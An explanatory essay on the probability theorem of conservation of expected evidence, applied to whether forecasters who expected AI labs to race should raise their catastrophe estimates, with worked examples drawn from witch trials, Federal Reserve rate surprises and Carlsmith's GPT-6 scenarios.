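# Conservation of expected evidence and the AI race that forecasters expected

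## What does it mean to have expected the evidence already?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory. It holds that the probability a person now gives a claim equals the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The theorem is relevant to the debate about artificial intelligence because many people who worried about AI predicted that the companies building the most capable systems would race one another, at some cost to safety. Those companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and are known in the field as labs, did race from 2023 on.

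In September 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported industry insiders' view that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Suppose two people read it, each with a catastrophe estimate, meaning a probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. One is alarmed and raises her estimate. The other leaves his unchanged. He says he always expected labs to race and allowed for that when he settled on his number. Both can be right, but only under certain conditions, and stating them takes a little probability.

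### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The change from prior to posterior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

A driver thinks there is a 20% chance that her car's battery is dying. She estimates that the car would fail to start on 60% of cold mornings if the battery were dying, and on 10%, for some other reason, if it were healthy. The likelihood ratio of a failed start is therefore 6. One cold morning the car does not start. Her prior odds on a dying battery were 1 to 4 (20% against 80%). She multiplies them by 6 and gets 6 to 4, a posterior of 60%.

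If the car had started, she would have learned something too. The car had a 40% chance of starting with a dying battery and a 90% chance with a healthy one, a ratio of 4 to 9, so her probability that the battery was dying would have dropped to 10%.

When an event is equally probable whether a hypothesis is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however frightening the event is. If someone thinks labs are equally likely to race whether AI turns out well or badly, seeing them race gives that person no reason to change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

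### The theorem

Before that cold morning, the driver could have worked out the probabilities she might end up with. Her overall probability of a failed start was 20% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). So she had a 20% chance of finishing the morning at 60% and an 80% chance of finishing it at 10%. The weighted average of those is 20%, the same probability she started with.

This happens with any numbers. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. The theorem is:

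P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The proof takes two lines. Either E happens or it does not, so the cases in which H is true divide into two groups:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) is P(H|E)P(E), and likewise for not E, so:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The driver's belief had a 20% chance of rising by 40 points and an 80% chance of falling by 10. Both products are 8 points, so the expected change was zero. A result that someone thinks is probable can change their belief only a little, and the improbable result must change it a lot in the other direction.

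Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, describe a case closer to that of someone who saw the AI race coming. An analyst watches a series of trials, each a success or a failure. Either successes come exactly half the time, as with a fair coin, or they come at some other rate, and she has no idea which. She starts at 50% on each possibility. The first five trials are all successes, which raises her probability for the unknown rate to 84%. She now expects the sixth trial to succeed with a probability of about 80%. If it does, her probability for the unknown rate rises 6 points to 90%. If it fails, that probability falls 24 points to 60%. An 80% chance of gaining 6 points balances a 20% chance of losing 24, and her expected gains and losses also balance if she looks 100 billion trials ahead.

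Her sixth success is an example of expected evidence. It still raises her confidence, but most of the increase came earlier, over the five trials that led her to expect it.

The theorem takes its average using the person's own probabilities, so it tests whether they are consistent but does not guarantee that they are accurate. Someone with foolish expectations can pass this test. Metodiev and colleagues point out that if merely thinking about what might happen gives a person cause to change her prior, she had specified her hypotheses wrongly or incompletely to begin with.

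Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, proposed the name in a 2007 blog post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, but the result is older. LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, has a reference entry, also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, that gives the names law of total expectation and law of iterated expectations. Others call it the martingale property, after the martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. Some philosophers prefer "reflection principle", and the post *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* uses that term for the requirement that a person's prior match her best estimate of her later beliefs. Metodiev and colleagues and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, both cite an earlier statement in Michael Goldstein's 1983 article "The prevision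 of a prevision" ("prevision" is an older word for expectation). The mathematician Joseph Doob had already compared learning to a fair game against nature in 1971.

### The witch trials

Yudkowsky's example of what goes wrong without the theorem comes from Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee anonymously published an attack on the way German courts tried them. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, an English extract from the book, follows an accused woman whom Spee calls Gaia. A bad life is evidence against her, and so is a good one, since witches try to appear virtuous. In prison, fear shows a guilty conscience, and calm shows the boldness typical of witches. If people flee when they hear that someone has denounced them, that proves their guilt, and if they stay, the devil is holding them in place. Even a successful defence counts against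 Gaia, because an innocent woman would not be so eloquent.

Each inference sounds passable alone, and most people would only ever hear one of them, because a given woman was either afraid or calm. Yudkowsky observes that Spee's work as a confessor let him see all of them.

If one possible observation would make a hypothesis more likely, another must make it less likely. Suppose a judge thinks Gaia is 30% likely to be a witch, and would go to 50% if she showed fear and 40% if she did not. Whatever chance he gives to her being afraid, the weighted average of his later beliefs lies between 40% and 50%, when it should equal the 30% he started with. Either he should have started higher, or he is misreading the signs. If fear is more common among witches than among innocent women, then calm must be less common among witches, and seeing it should count in Gaia's favour. Spee gives the explanations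 that the judges left out. An innocent woman might well be afraid because she has heard about the tortures, or calm because she knows she has done nothing.

People who follow AI can end up in the judge's position without noticing. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, called for a slowdown in AI development. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* examines the episode for the Council on Foreign Relations. Imagine someone who raises her estimate of catastrophe when labs speed up, because speed is dangerous, and raises it again when their leaders ask to slow down, because they must have seen something terrible. Raising it both times is not necessarily a mistake, since a call for restraint is not the exact opposite of racing and may well carry information about how dangerous the technology is. But if she expects her estimate to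 rise on average whatever the labs do, her present estimate is too low.

The reader who shrugs at the race is under the same constraint. If he thinks racing makes catastrophe more likely, but seeing the labs race barely raises his estimate of that risk because he was nearly sure they would, then real restraint by the labs would have had to lower his estimate by much more.

### Where "priced in" comes from

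His phrase is one that traders use. *Efficient Capital Markets*, by Jones and Netter, summarises the theory of efficient markets, in which a share price already reflects what investors expect given the information they have. Tomorrow's price should therefore change only if their expectations do. Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, first published in 1965, derived a martingale property for prices from a general model of this kind. This is the same idea as the driver's average, applied to a price instead of a belief.

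Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave an example in a speech, *Monetary policy and the stock market* (Bernanke, 2003). He described research with the economist Kenneth Kuttner on 131 dates between 1989 and 2002 when the Fed met or changed its interest rate. They used prices from a futures market, where investors bet on that rate, to divide each decision into a part that investors had expected and a part that surprised them. On 6 November 2002, the Fed cut the rate by 50 basis points, or half a percentage point. Investors had expected a cut of about 31 basis points on average, so only 19 were a surprise. Over the whole sample, a surprise cut of one basis point raised share prices by about 4.7 basis points. The expected part of a change had small and statistically insignificant effects.

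Bernanke added that if the Fed had done nothing that day, by his method that would have counted as a surprise tightening of 31 basis points. He also said that an average expected cut of 31 basis points would fit a market in which 62% of investors expected the full cut and 38% expected none. If those shares are treated as probabilities, the figures satisfy the theorem, because a 62% chance of a 19-point surprise easing balances a 38% chance of a 31-point surprise tightening. Although investors as a group thought the cut more likely than not, they had priced in only about three-fifths of it.

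So an event can be partly "priced in", and careful users of the phrase allow for that. *genericmodel's shortform*, a forum post about AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. The method has kept working as models have grown. The writer counts this as good news but not as a massive update, because they had expected it to work for quite a while.

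To say that the race is "already priced in" is to claim that someone expected the labs to race and that their present estimate of the risk of catastrophe already reflects it. If that is true, raising the estimate again because the labs are racing counts the same evidence twice. The comparison with markets is imperfect because few people record their expectations about AI, whereas Bernanke could use the futures price from the day before the cut to see what investors had expected.

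### What counts as racing

Racing here means that AI labs move faster, or with less caution, than they would if they had no competitors. A lab that releases models quickly because customers want them, or because its researchers have had a good year, is not racing by this definition.

The word "race" also covers more than one contest. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers, and calls both barely controlled. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the contest with China is a race or that it is worth running. The predictions discussed here are about the race among companies.

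Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, has a more basic objection to race talk. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that people are building AI very fast and say that they are racing. She disputes that going fast is clearly in their interest, even their selfish interest. Chess champions may play chess as hard as they can, she writes, but if every prize in the building is for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. Her title compares the AI race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

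She had set out the reasoning three years earlier in Time. In a classic arms race, both sides spend money without gaining on each other, but neither can stop without losing. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case a side can lose by rushing. She compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person's sprint could drop everyone into the water.

Martin describes the labs' view differently, as a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. The two accounts are compatible, since Martin reports how the companies see their position and Grace points out that people can be wrong about the game they are in. News that labs are moving fast is good evidence that they are racing. It is much weaker evidence that their incentives leave them no choice, and it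 does not by itself show that coordination is hopeless.

### Three hypotheses, one piece of news

The two readers may also be answering different questions. At least three hypotheses are in play whenever a lab does something that looks like racing:

- that labs race;
- that their safety pledges hold under pressure;
- that AI leads to catastrophe.

Each claim has its own prior, and the same news can have a different likelihood ratio for each. In 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company dropped its core promise to pause development of more powerful models if suitable safeguards were not ready, a commitment that earlier versions had included, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Someone already 97% sure that labs race could learn almost nothing about racing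 from this. If the same person had given even odds that pledges would hold, they could learn a good deal about pledges. How much that should change their estimate of catastrophe depends on how much protection they had thought the pledge gave.

*Have we already lost?* (2026) lists reasons its writer has grown more pessimistic since 2024, the first being that companies' voluntary commitments now seem unlikely to hold. The writer had helped to set out the original idea of RSPs, under which companies would halt development if tests found dangerous capabilities. A person could change their mind about such pledges without being at all surprised that labs compete.

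One reader can have both reactions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* called the news probably not "a huge surprise" and then "unnerving all the same". These need not conflict, because a person can be frightened by something she fully expected. Her fear does not show whether her estimate has moved.

The alarmed reader and the one who shrugs can both be right if he expected the racing more firmly than she did, or if she is reacting to the pledges and he is reacting to the racing. They may also differ over detail, since a person can be sure that labs will race and still be wrong about how hard. But if they are considering the same hypothesis, started with the same prior, and agree on how probable the news was if that hypothesis were true and if it were false, only one posterior is correct, so at least one of them is wrong.

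## How far can confirmed racing move someone who expected it?

Once it's clear that labs are racing, how far someone who expected it should update his view depends on how sure he was and how much worse he thinks racing makes the outlook. The simplest case treats racing as a yes-or-no event and ignores how hard or how fast the labs race.

Call that event R, and let H be the hypothesis that AI leads to catastrophe. A forecaster who does not yet know whether R will happen gives it a probability r. Her catastrophe estimate will be a if the labs race and b if they do not. In the notation of the theorem, a is P(H|R) and b is P(H|not R), so her present estimate is:

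P(H) = ra + (1 − r)b

If the labs race, her estimate goes from P(H) to a, which is a rise of:

a − ra − (1 − r)b = (1 − r)(a − b)

If they do not, it goes from P(H) to b, which is a fall of:

ra + (1 − r)b − b = r(a − b)

The gap a − b is the difference racing makes to her estimate. Because she expected the race, her estimate is already a fraction r of the way from b to a, and seeing the race happen moves it the rest of the way.

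Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 40% if the labs race and 15% if they do not. The table shows how far confirmed racing would move her estimate for four values of r.

| Probability given to racing (r) | Estimate beforehand | Rise if labs race | Fall if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 35% | 5 points | 20 points |
| 95% | 38.75% | 1.25 points | 23.75 points |
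| 99% | 39.75% | 0.25 points | 24.75 points |

If she gave racing a 95% chance, seeing the labs race adds 1.25 points to her estimate, while seeing them hold back would have subtracted 23.75, or 19 times as much. That ratio equals her odds on racing, 95 to 5, for any a and b.

Every row ends at 40% once the labs race, so a forecaster who moved a quarter of a point is now as worried as one who moved 12.5 points, but she became worried earlier. The two people who read the Axios article could match the first and third rows of this table, in which case they now agree.

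The rise can also be small because someone thinks racing hardly matters. With a at 40% and b at 38%, she would gain only one point from the news even if she had given racing only a 50% chance. The forecaster in the third row has a similarly small rise, but would have dropped nearly 24 points if the labs had shown restraint, while she would have dropped only one.

### The ceiling

Few people ever state their a and b. A cruder limit needs only the catastrophe estimate and the probability of racing. The chance that labs race *and* catastrophe follows cannot exceed the chance of catastrophe overall, so:

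P(H|R) = P(H and R)/r ≤ P(H)/r

A forecaster who gave catastrophe a 10% chance and racing a 95% chance can rise to at most 10.5% (10% divided by 0.95) on learning that the labs are racing, and she gets that far only if she thought catastrophe impossible without a race. This formula is less useful for high estimates, since 90% divided by 0.8 is more than 100%, but a simpler limit covers every case. Her estimate rises by (1 − r)(a − b), where r is the probability she gave racing, and a and b are her probabilities of catastrophe with and without a race. Because a − b cannot be more than 100 points, the rise cannot be more than 1 − r, which is 5 points for someone who gave racing a 95% chance.

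We can also use the ceiling to work out, from how far someone's estimate moved, the highest chance she could have given racing beforehand. If her estimate rose from 10% to 20% purely because labs raced, and she was consistent, she had given racing at most a 50% chance. If it rose to 30%, she had given racing at most a one-in-three chance.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, found a problem of this kind in his own estimates. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI is built, which is a little under 8%. He should therefore have expected to be about 92% confident of survival when such systems arrived, but he realised that he did not expect to feel nearly that safe.

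Many small confirmations can add up to a large rise in a forecaster's catastrophe estimate only if they were separate predictions. Suppose she made ten independent predictions about the labs, each with 95% confidence, and all ten came true. She had given that outcome only a 60% chance, so her estimate could grow by up to two-thirds. But if the ten predictions were all versions of "the labs will race", one fact would settle most of them. The chance that all ten would come true was then close to 95%, so her estimate could grow by only about 5%. A tenth article reporting that labs compete adds almost nothing to the first nine, unless it reveals something about how hard they are competing.

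Real people probably move further than this. In the table's third row, the news that labs race has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Participants overreacted to signals that were correct less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 corresponds to a signal that is correct about 51% of the time, well inside the range where people overreact. A forecaster who treated the news as twice as strong would raise their estimate by 2.5 points instead of 1.25.

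That experiment was abstract and the stakes were low, so Augenblick and colleagues also looked at sports betting and at options on the American stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, but this pattern weakened or reversed when it was near. The outcome of the AI race may be years away, so if the pattern carries over, people are likely to overreact at first to news about it.

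### Can a good reasoner see an update coming?

A forecaster who is 95% sure that labs will race, and who thinks racing is dangerous, is also 95% sure that her catastrophe estimate will rise. This is a predictable update, meaning a change whose direction she can foresee. A good reasoner can be in this position, though many people believe otherwise. They argue that if she knows she will be more worried tomorrow, she should be more worried today.

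Her estimate is already 38.75% because she expects the race. If she moved it to 40% now, she would be ignoring the 1 in 20 chance that it will soon drop to 15%.

In Carlsmith's example, someone is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. He is 99% sure that his confidence will rise to 100%, but he can't raise it to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. The forum post *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists six mistakes, the first of which is thinking that you can't predict which way your belief will move. Its example is a universal law. Someone who mostly believes the law expects to see no counterexample today, and when none turns up, her belief grows slightly. She can be as confident that her belief will grow as she is in the law itself. The direction is unpredictable in symmetric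 cases, where she starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way, which may be why the mistaken rule sounds right.

Yudkowsky's original post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, did not make this mistake, but it still appears in technical work, often beside the correct equation. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models update their beliefs sensibly as they reason. They informally describe the theorem as saying that the direction of an update should not be predictable in advance, but their formula requires only that the average update be zero, and their test also uses the average. They had a second model judge how strongly the first believed a claim at the start and end of its reasoning, then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. It often did, and models tended to move further towards whatever they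 already favoured. He, Shirado and colleagues considered a test based on direction alone but rejected it, partly because it ignored the size of the updates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies a version of the same test to models choosing laboratory experiments, and uses the same loose wording about direction a few lines above an equation for the average.

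Carlsmith's main example is about AI itself. Writing in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, he imagined someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of AI doom at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Her estimate today should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A forecaster's credence has an 80% chance of rising 8 points and a 20% chance of falling 32. The expected gain (0.8 × 8) and the expected loss (0.2 × 32) are both 6.4 points, so the average change is zero, even though she would be right to bet on a rise.

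Now suppose she gives a lower number today, because GPT-6 is a long way off and does not frighten her yet. She says 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it is not, which makes 18% overall. Carlsmith shows how she could lose money. Someone offers her a deal in which, only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, she must sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. She agrees because she expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her by then. GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she is more alarmed than she had predicted, and her estimate rises to 50%. She must now sell the ticket for $30 when she values it at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.) Her rise was predictable in the objectionable sense, because no possible fall in her estimate offset it.

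OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, so the example is no longer hypothetical. If nothing else has changed their mind since, anyone who held Carlsmith's illustrative numbers should now be at 50% if they find the model scary smart and at 10% if they are unimpressed. They can stay at 42% only if they cannot tell how smart it is.

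### One chance in x

According to Carlsmith, a forecaster should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that her estimate will grow x-fold, however many years of evidence about AI she expects to see. If her estimate is 1% today, she should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

The reason is the ceiling again. Let p be her present estimate and q the chance that it ever reaches x times p. Imagine that she stops updating the first time it gets there. Her estimate at the end must still average p, and in the remaining cases it cannot be below zero. So:

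p ≥ q × xp, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) notes that someone who updates correctly can go from 5% to certainty at most 5% of the time. This is the extreme case of a general limit that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939.

The rule is severe for sceptics with very low estimates. In Carlsmith's example, a sceptic who puts the risk at one in five million should give no more than one chance in 10,000 to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If an impressive new model then makes him feel that the risk might be 1%, the model needs to have astonished him, which it can't have done if he thought progress was right on trend. The rule applies equally to pessimists, who give a very low chance that things go well. Someone 99.99% sure of doom should give less than a 1% chance to ever coming down to 99%.

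Conservation of expected evidence also limits how often a person's estimate can swing back and forth. Suppose a forecaster raises her probability of a bad outcome from 20% to 30% whenever labs speed up, and lowers it to 20% whenever their leaders call for restraint. Each rise can have had a probability of at most two-thirds, and each fall at most seven-eighths, because a fall takes her probability of a good outcome from 70% to 80%. Ten round trips in a row should have had less than a 0.5% chance of happening.

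Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test. They add up the squares of all the changes in a person's estimate and call the total movement. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. A person who starts at 20% and eventually learns the truth should expect a total movement of 0.16, which is the movement in eight of those round trips. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014, and found that movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by about 20%.

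### The waterfall

Predictable updates should often go towards what the person thinks is true. Someone who doubts that AI will end in catastrophe would then usually expect to grow less worried over the years, and growing more worried would be a bad sign. Carlsmith thinks this holds in many situations, but he gives a counterexample that he credits to Katja Grace.

A man is in a boat on a river. He is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, he thinks it is 90% likely to be small, in which case he will survive, and 10% likely to be big, in which case he will die. He therefore puts his chance of dying at 8%. He is 80% sure that he will reach the one-mile point, see no sign, and raise that estimate, but only to 10%.

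The arithmetic is the same as for the race. An 80% chance of rising 2 points balances a 20% chance of falling 8. His estimate also rises all the way to the ceiling (8% divided by 0.8 is 10%), because nothing would kill him if there were no waterfall. After that, the waterfall will probably turn out to be small, and his fear will disappear.

Someone who thinks that labs will probably race, and that the race will probably end well, is in a similar position. She can expect to be somewhat more worried once the race is under way, and to stay that way until she learns how dangerous it is. This holds only if she learns about the danger late. If the man could hear from a mile off how big the waterfall was, the sound would usually reassure him before the missing sign could worry him. Carlsmith considers it an open question how early the corresponding clues about AI will arrive.

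The man in the example can justify a rise of two points, but he could not justify jumping to 50% at the one-mile mark when the river looked just as he had predicted.

### If good forecasts drift, does the theorem still constrain anyone?

Estimates on public forecasting sites often drift in one direction for months. Some observers take this as proof that the forecasters update too slowly, since they could have moved all the way at once. Others object that the drift is often rational. If they are right, someone whose estimated probability of catastrophe rises a little with each month's news from the labs may have done nothing wrong, and the theorem no longer seems to constrain such updates.

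Their point about drift is correct, and it is clearest for questions with a deadline. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 1% chance each month that the leading labs will agree to a joint pause. Her chance of an agreement within two years is 21.4%. After one month without an agreement, her chance of one by the same deadline is 20.6%. She was 99% sure of that small fall, and the other 1% was the chance of a jump to 100%. Each further month without an agreement brings another small fall, which doesn't mean she is updating too slowly.

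Using the table's figures, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if there is a pause within the two years and 40% if there is not. Her starting estimate is 34.6%. If no pause comes, it rises by about a fifth of a point each month for 24 months, for a total of 5.4 points, and she could foresee every rise. Her estimate would rise by the same total if she got the news all at once. She began with a 78.6% chance of no pause, so the formula for a single yes-or-no event multiplies the remaining 21.4% by the 25-point gap between her two figures, which also gives 5.4 points.

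The total size of a run of increases in a forecaster's probability may be a sign of error, but its length alone is not. If a forecaster moves gradually from 10% to 40% over several years of headlines, her original 10% implied at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 40%. Perhaps the evidence really was that surprising, but her forecasts don't support a claim that everything went as she expected.

The path of one person's estimate can seldom show on its own whether she is updating well. Augenblick and Rabin note that no single series of very small movements is enough to show that someone is updating badly. A better check is calibration over many questions, meaning whether events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster who updates too slowly will tend to give likely events too low a probability. There is no such track record for AI catastrophe, so her estimates have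 to be checked mainly against her own stated expectations.

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, raises a more radical objection by arguing against conservation of expected evidence itself. Standard Bayesianism already allows a person to rationally predict in which direction her beliefs will change, as the newspaper example shows, although *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply defending the orthodox view, describes this as Dorst's departure from it. He actually departs from it by allowing the *average* change to be predictable. He argues that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, so that a person cannot be sure what she ought to conclude from it. He can therefore accept the algebra behind the ceiling and still deny that someone who sees R must end up at the P(H|R) she held beforehand. A forecaster who found the race hard to interpret when it came might appeal to his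 argument, but that would be hard to reconcile with a claim to have seen it coming and already worked out what it meant.

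## What if the racing was expected but its degree, speed or details were not?

So far we have treated racing as a single event that either happens or doesn't. But "the labs race" can mean anything from labs hurrying a launch by two weeks to labs releasing a model they believe to be dangerous because a rival is about to do the same. A forecaster can be almost certain that something in this range will happen but have little idea what it will be.

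### How hard the labs race

Suppose a forecaster gives racing a 95% chance and thinks it could be mild, typical or extreme. In mild racing, the labs bring releases forward but still finish their usual safety tests. In typical racing, they cut some of those tests short. In extreme racing, they skip tests that their own staff consider essential. If the labs race, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the racing will be mild, a 50% chance that it will be typical and a 20% chance that it will be extreme. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if racing is mild, 35% if it is typical, 60% if it is extreme and 15% if there is no racing.

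By the theorem, her estimate given racing must equal the average over the three degrees:

0.3 × 25% + 0.5 × 35% + 0.2 × 60% = 37%

Her present estimate also allows for the chance that the labs do not race:

0.95 × 37% + 0.05 × 15% = 35.9%

If she learns only that the labs are racing, her estimate rises 1.1 points to 37%. If she also learns how hard they are racing, it can move a long way in either direction.

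| What she learns | Probability beforehand | Estimate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 5% | 15% | −20.9 points |
| Mild racing | 28.5% | 25% | −10.9 points |
| Typical racing | 47.5% | 35% | −0.9 points |
| Extreme racing | 19% | 60% | +24.1 points |

In the row for typical racing, the labs have raced, as she expected, and to the degree she thought most likely, yet she ends up slightly less worried than before. Her earlier 35.9% included a 19% chance of extreme racing, which she can now rule out. She can also rule out the two better outcomes, but that raises her estimate slightly less than ruling out extreme racing lowers it.

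Whether she should expect to become more or less worried depends on how much she is about to learn. She has a 95% chance of becoming more worried if she learns only whether the labs race, but an 81% chance of becoming less worried if she also learns how hard they race.

Her total change is the sum of two parts. As before, let r be the probability she gave racing, and a and b her estimates with and without it. Write aᵢ for her estimate given one particular degree of racing. Then:

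aᵢ − P(H) = (1 − r)(a − b) + (aᵢ − a)

The first part confirms the direction and adds 1.1 points, whatever the degree. The second part is the surprise about degree, which adds 23 points if racing is extreme, subtracts 2 if it is typical and subtracts 12 if it is mild.

The 5-point limit applies when someone who was 95% sure of a race learns only that it is happening. She had given extreme racing a 19% chance, so learning that the racing is extreme could raise her confidence in a hypothesis by up to 81 points.

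A second forecaster might agree with all these catastrophe estimates and, like the first, give racing a 95% chance, but expect it to be extreme. Assuming the labs race, he gives mild racing 10%, typical racing 30% and extreme racing 60%, so his initial estimate of catastrophe is 47.3%. Typical racing lowers his estimate by 12.3 points but hardly changes the first forecaster's. Extreme racing raises his estimate by 12.7 points, about half as much as it raises hers.

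In practice, forecasters have to infer the degree of racing from reports, such as one that a lab has cut its safety testing from months to weeks. Suppose the first forecaster already knows that the labs are racing, and thinks such a report would appear 20% of the time if racing were mild, 40% if it were typical and 80% if it were extreme. Overall, she gives it a 42% chance. If it appears, her probability of extreme racing rises from 20% to 38% and her catastrophe estimate from 37% to 43.1%. If it never appears, her catastrophe estimate falls to 32.6%. (This assumes that the report matters only for what it shows about the degree of racing.) The 42% chance of a 6.1-point rise balances the 58% chance of a 4.4-point fall.

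The same rule applies to finer details. Her 60% estimate given extreme racing might be an average of 45% if governments step in and 75% if they don't, with an even chance of each. After she learns that racing is extreme, her estimate could still fall 15 points or rise another 15, depending on whether governments step in.

### How economists isolate a surprise

Central banking offers a real case of graded evidence, because investors often know that a rate change is coming but not how large it will be. Bernanke divided the November 2002 cut into expected and unexpected parts using a method that his co-author, Kuttner, had developed earlier in *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates* (2000). The method uses a futures contract that pays out according to the average overnight interest rate over a calendar month. When the Fed's decision comes, the rate implied by the contract moves only to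 the extent that investors had not foreseen it.

The movement needs scaling up, because a decision late in the month affects only the remaining days. For a decision on day d of a month with D days:

surprise = D/(D − d) × (futures rate that day − futures rate the day before)

expected part = actual change − surprise

Suppose the Fed cuts its rate by 25 basis points on the 10th of a 30-day month, and the futures rate falls by 10. Because the new rate will apply for only 20 of the 30 days, that fall implies a surprise of 15 basis points, and investors had expected the other 10 points of the cut. Investors may demand a small premium for holding the contract, which would distort its price as a forecast, but comparing two successive days also cancels out any premium that stays the same.

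The Fed cut rates by 25 basis points on 29 September 1998 and by the same amount on 15 October. By Kuttner's measure, investors had fully expected the first cut but had not expected any of the second, which came between scheduled meetings. The two cuts would look the same in a list of rate cuts, but only the second was news, and share prices rose by more than 4% that day.

Kuttner applied the method to 42 rate changes between 1989 and early 2000. When he combined the expected and unexpected parts, a one-point rise in the Fed's rate went with a rise of only 18 basis points in the yield on two-year government debt. When he separated them, a surprise rise of one point raised the yield by 61 basis points, while an expected rise had practically no effect. Earlier researchers had found only a weak connection between the Fed's actions and long-term interest rates in those years, and much of that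 weakness came from counting changes that investors already knew about.

Bernanke and Kuttner (2005) applied the method to shares in *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?*, the research that Bernanke described in his speech. Their main estimate is that an unexpected rate cut of 25 basis points raises broad stock indexes by about 1%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate falls by almost half when six unusual days are excluded.

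One of the six was 20 March 2001, when the Fed cut its rate by 50 basis points, roughly as the futures market had anticipated. Bernanke and Kuttner note that, according to press reports, many share investors were disappointed not to get 75, and the market lost more than 2%. The cut was in the direction everyone expected, but it was bad news for investors who had hoped for more. The first forecaster is in a similar position when racing turns out to be typical. The episode also shows a limit of the method, since the futures price reflected one group's expectations, and the people trading shares that day seem to have expected something else.

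### The same conduct, sooner

Labs can also behave just as a forecaster expected, only earlier. That bears mainly on how much time remains to make AI safe.

Suppose she thinks dangerously capable AI will arrive in either 6 or 10 years, with equal probability. She also thinks researchers will take between 2 and 12 years to develop adequate safeguards, with every time in that range equally likely. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the safeguards are ready in time and 50% if they are not.

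With 10 years, the safeguards have an 80% chance of being ready, which makes her estimate 18%. With 6 years, they have a 40% chance, which makes it 34%. Her present estimate is the average of the two, 26%. If the labs do something that convinces her they are on the 6-year schedule, her estimate rises by 8 points, even though they have been no more reckless than she expected. Proof that they were on the 10-year schedule would have lowered it by 8 points.

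One early step does not always mean that the whole schedule has sped up. A lab might release in March a model that it had planned for June, then take as long as usual over the next one. Bernanke and Kuttner faced the same difficulty, because many of the Fed's surprises may only have brought forward a change that investors considered almost inevitable. They compared each surprise with the change in the three-month-ahead futures rate, which was on average about two-thirds as large. A surprise cut of 25 basis points that lowered the expected rate three months ahead by the same amount raised share prices by about 1.5%. If the cut only came early and left that expected rate unchanged, the estimated rise was about 0.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

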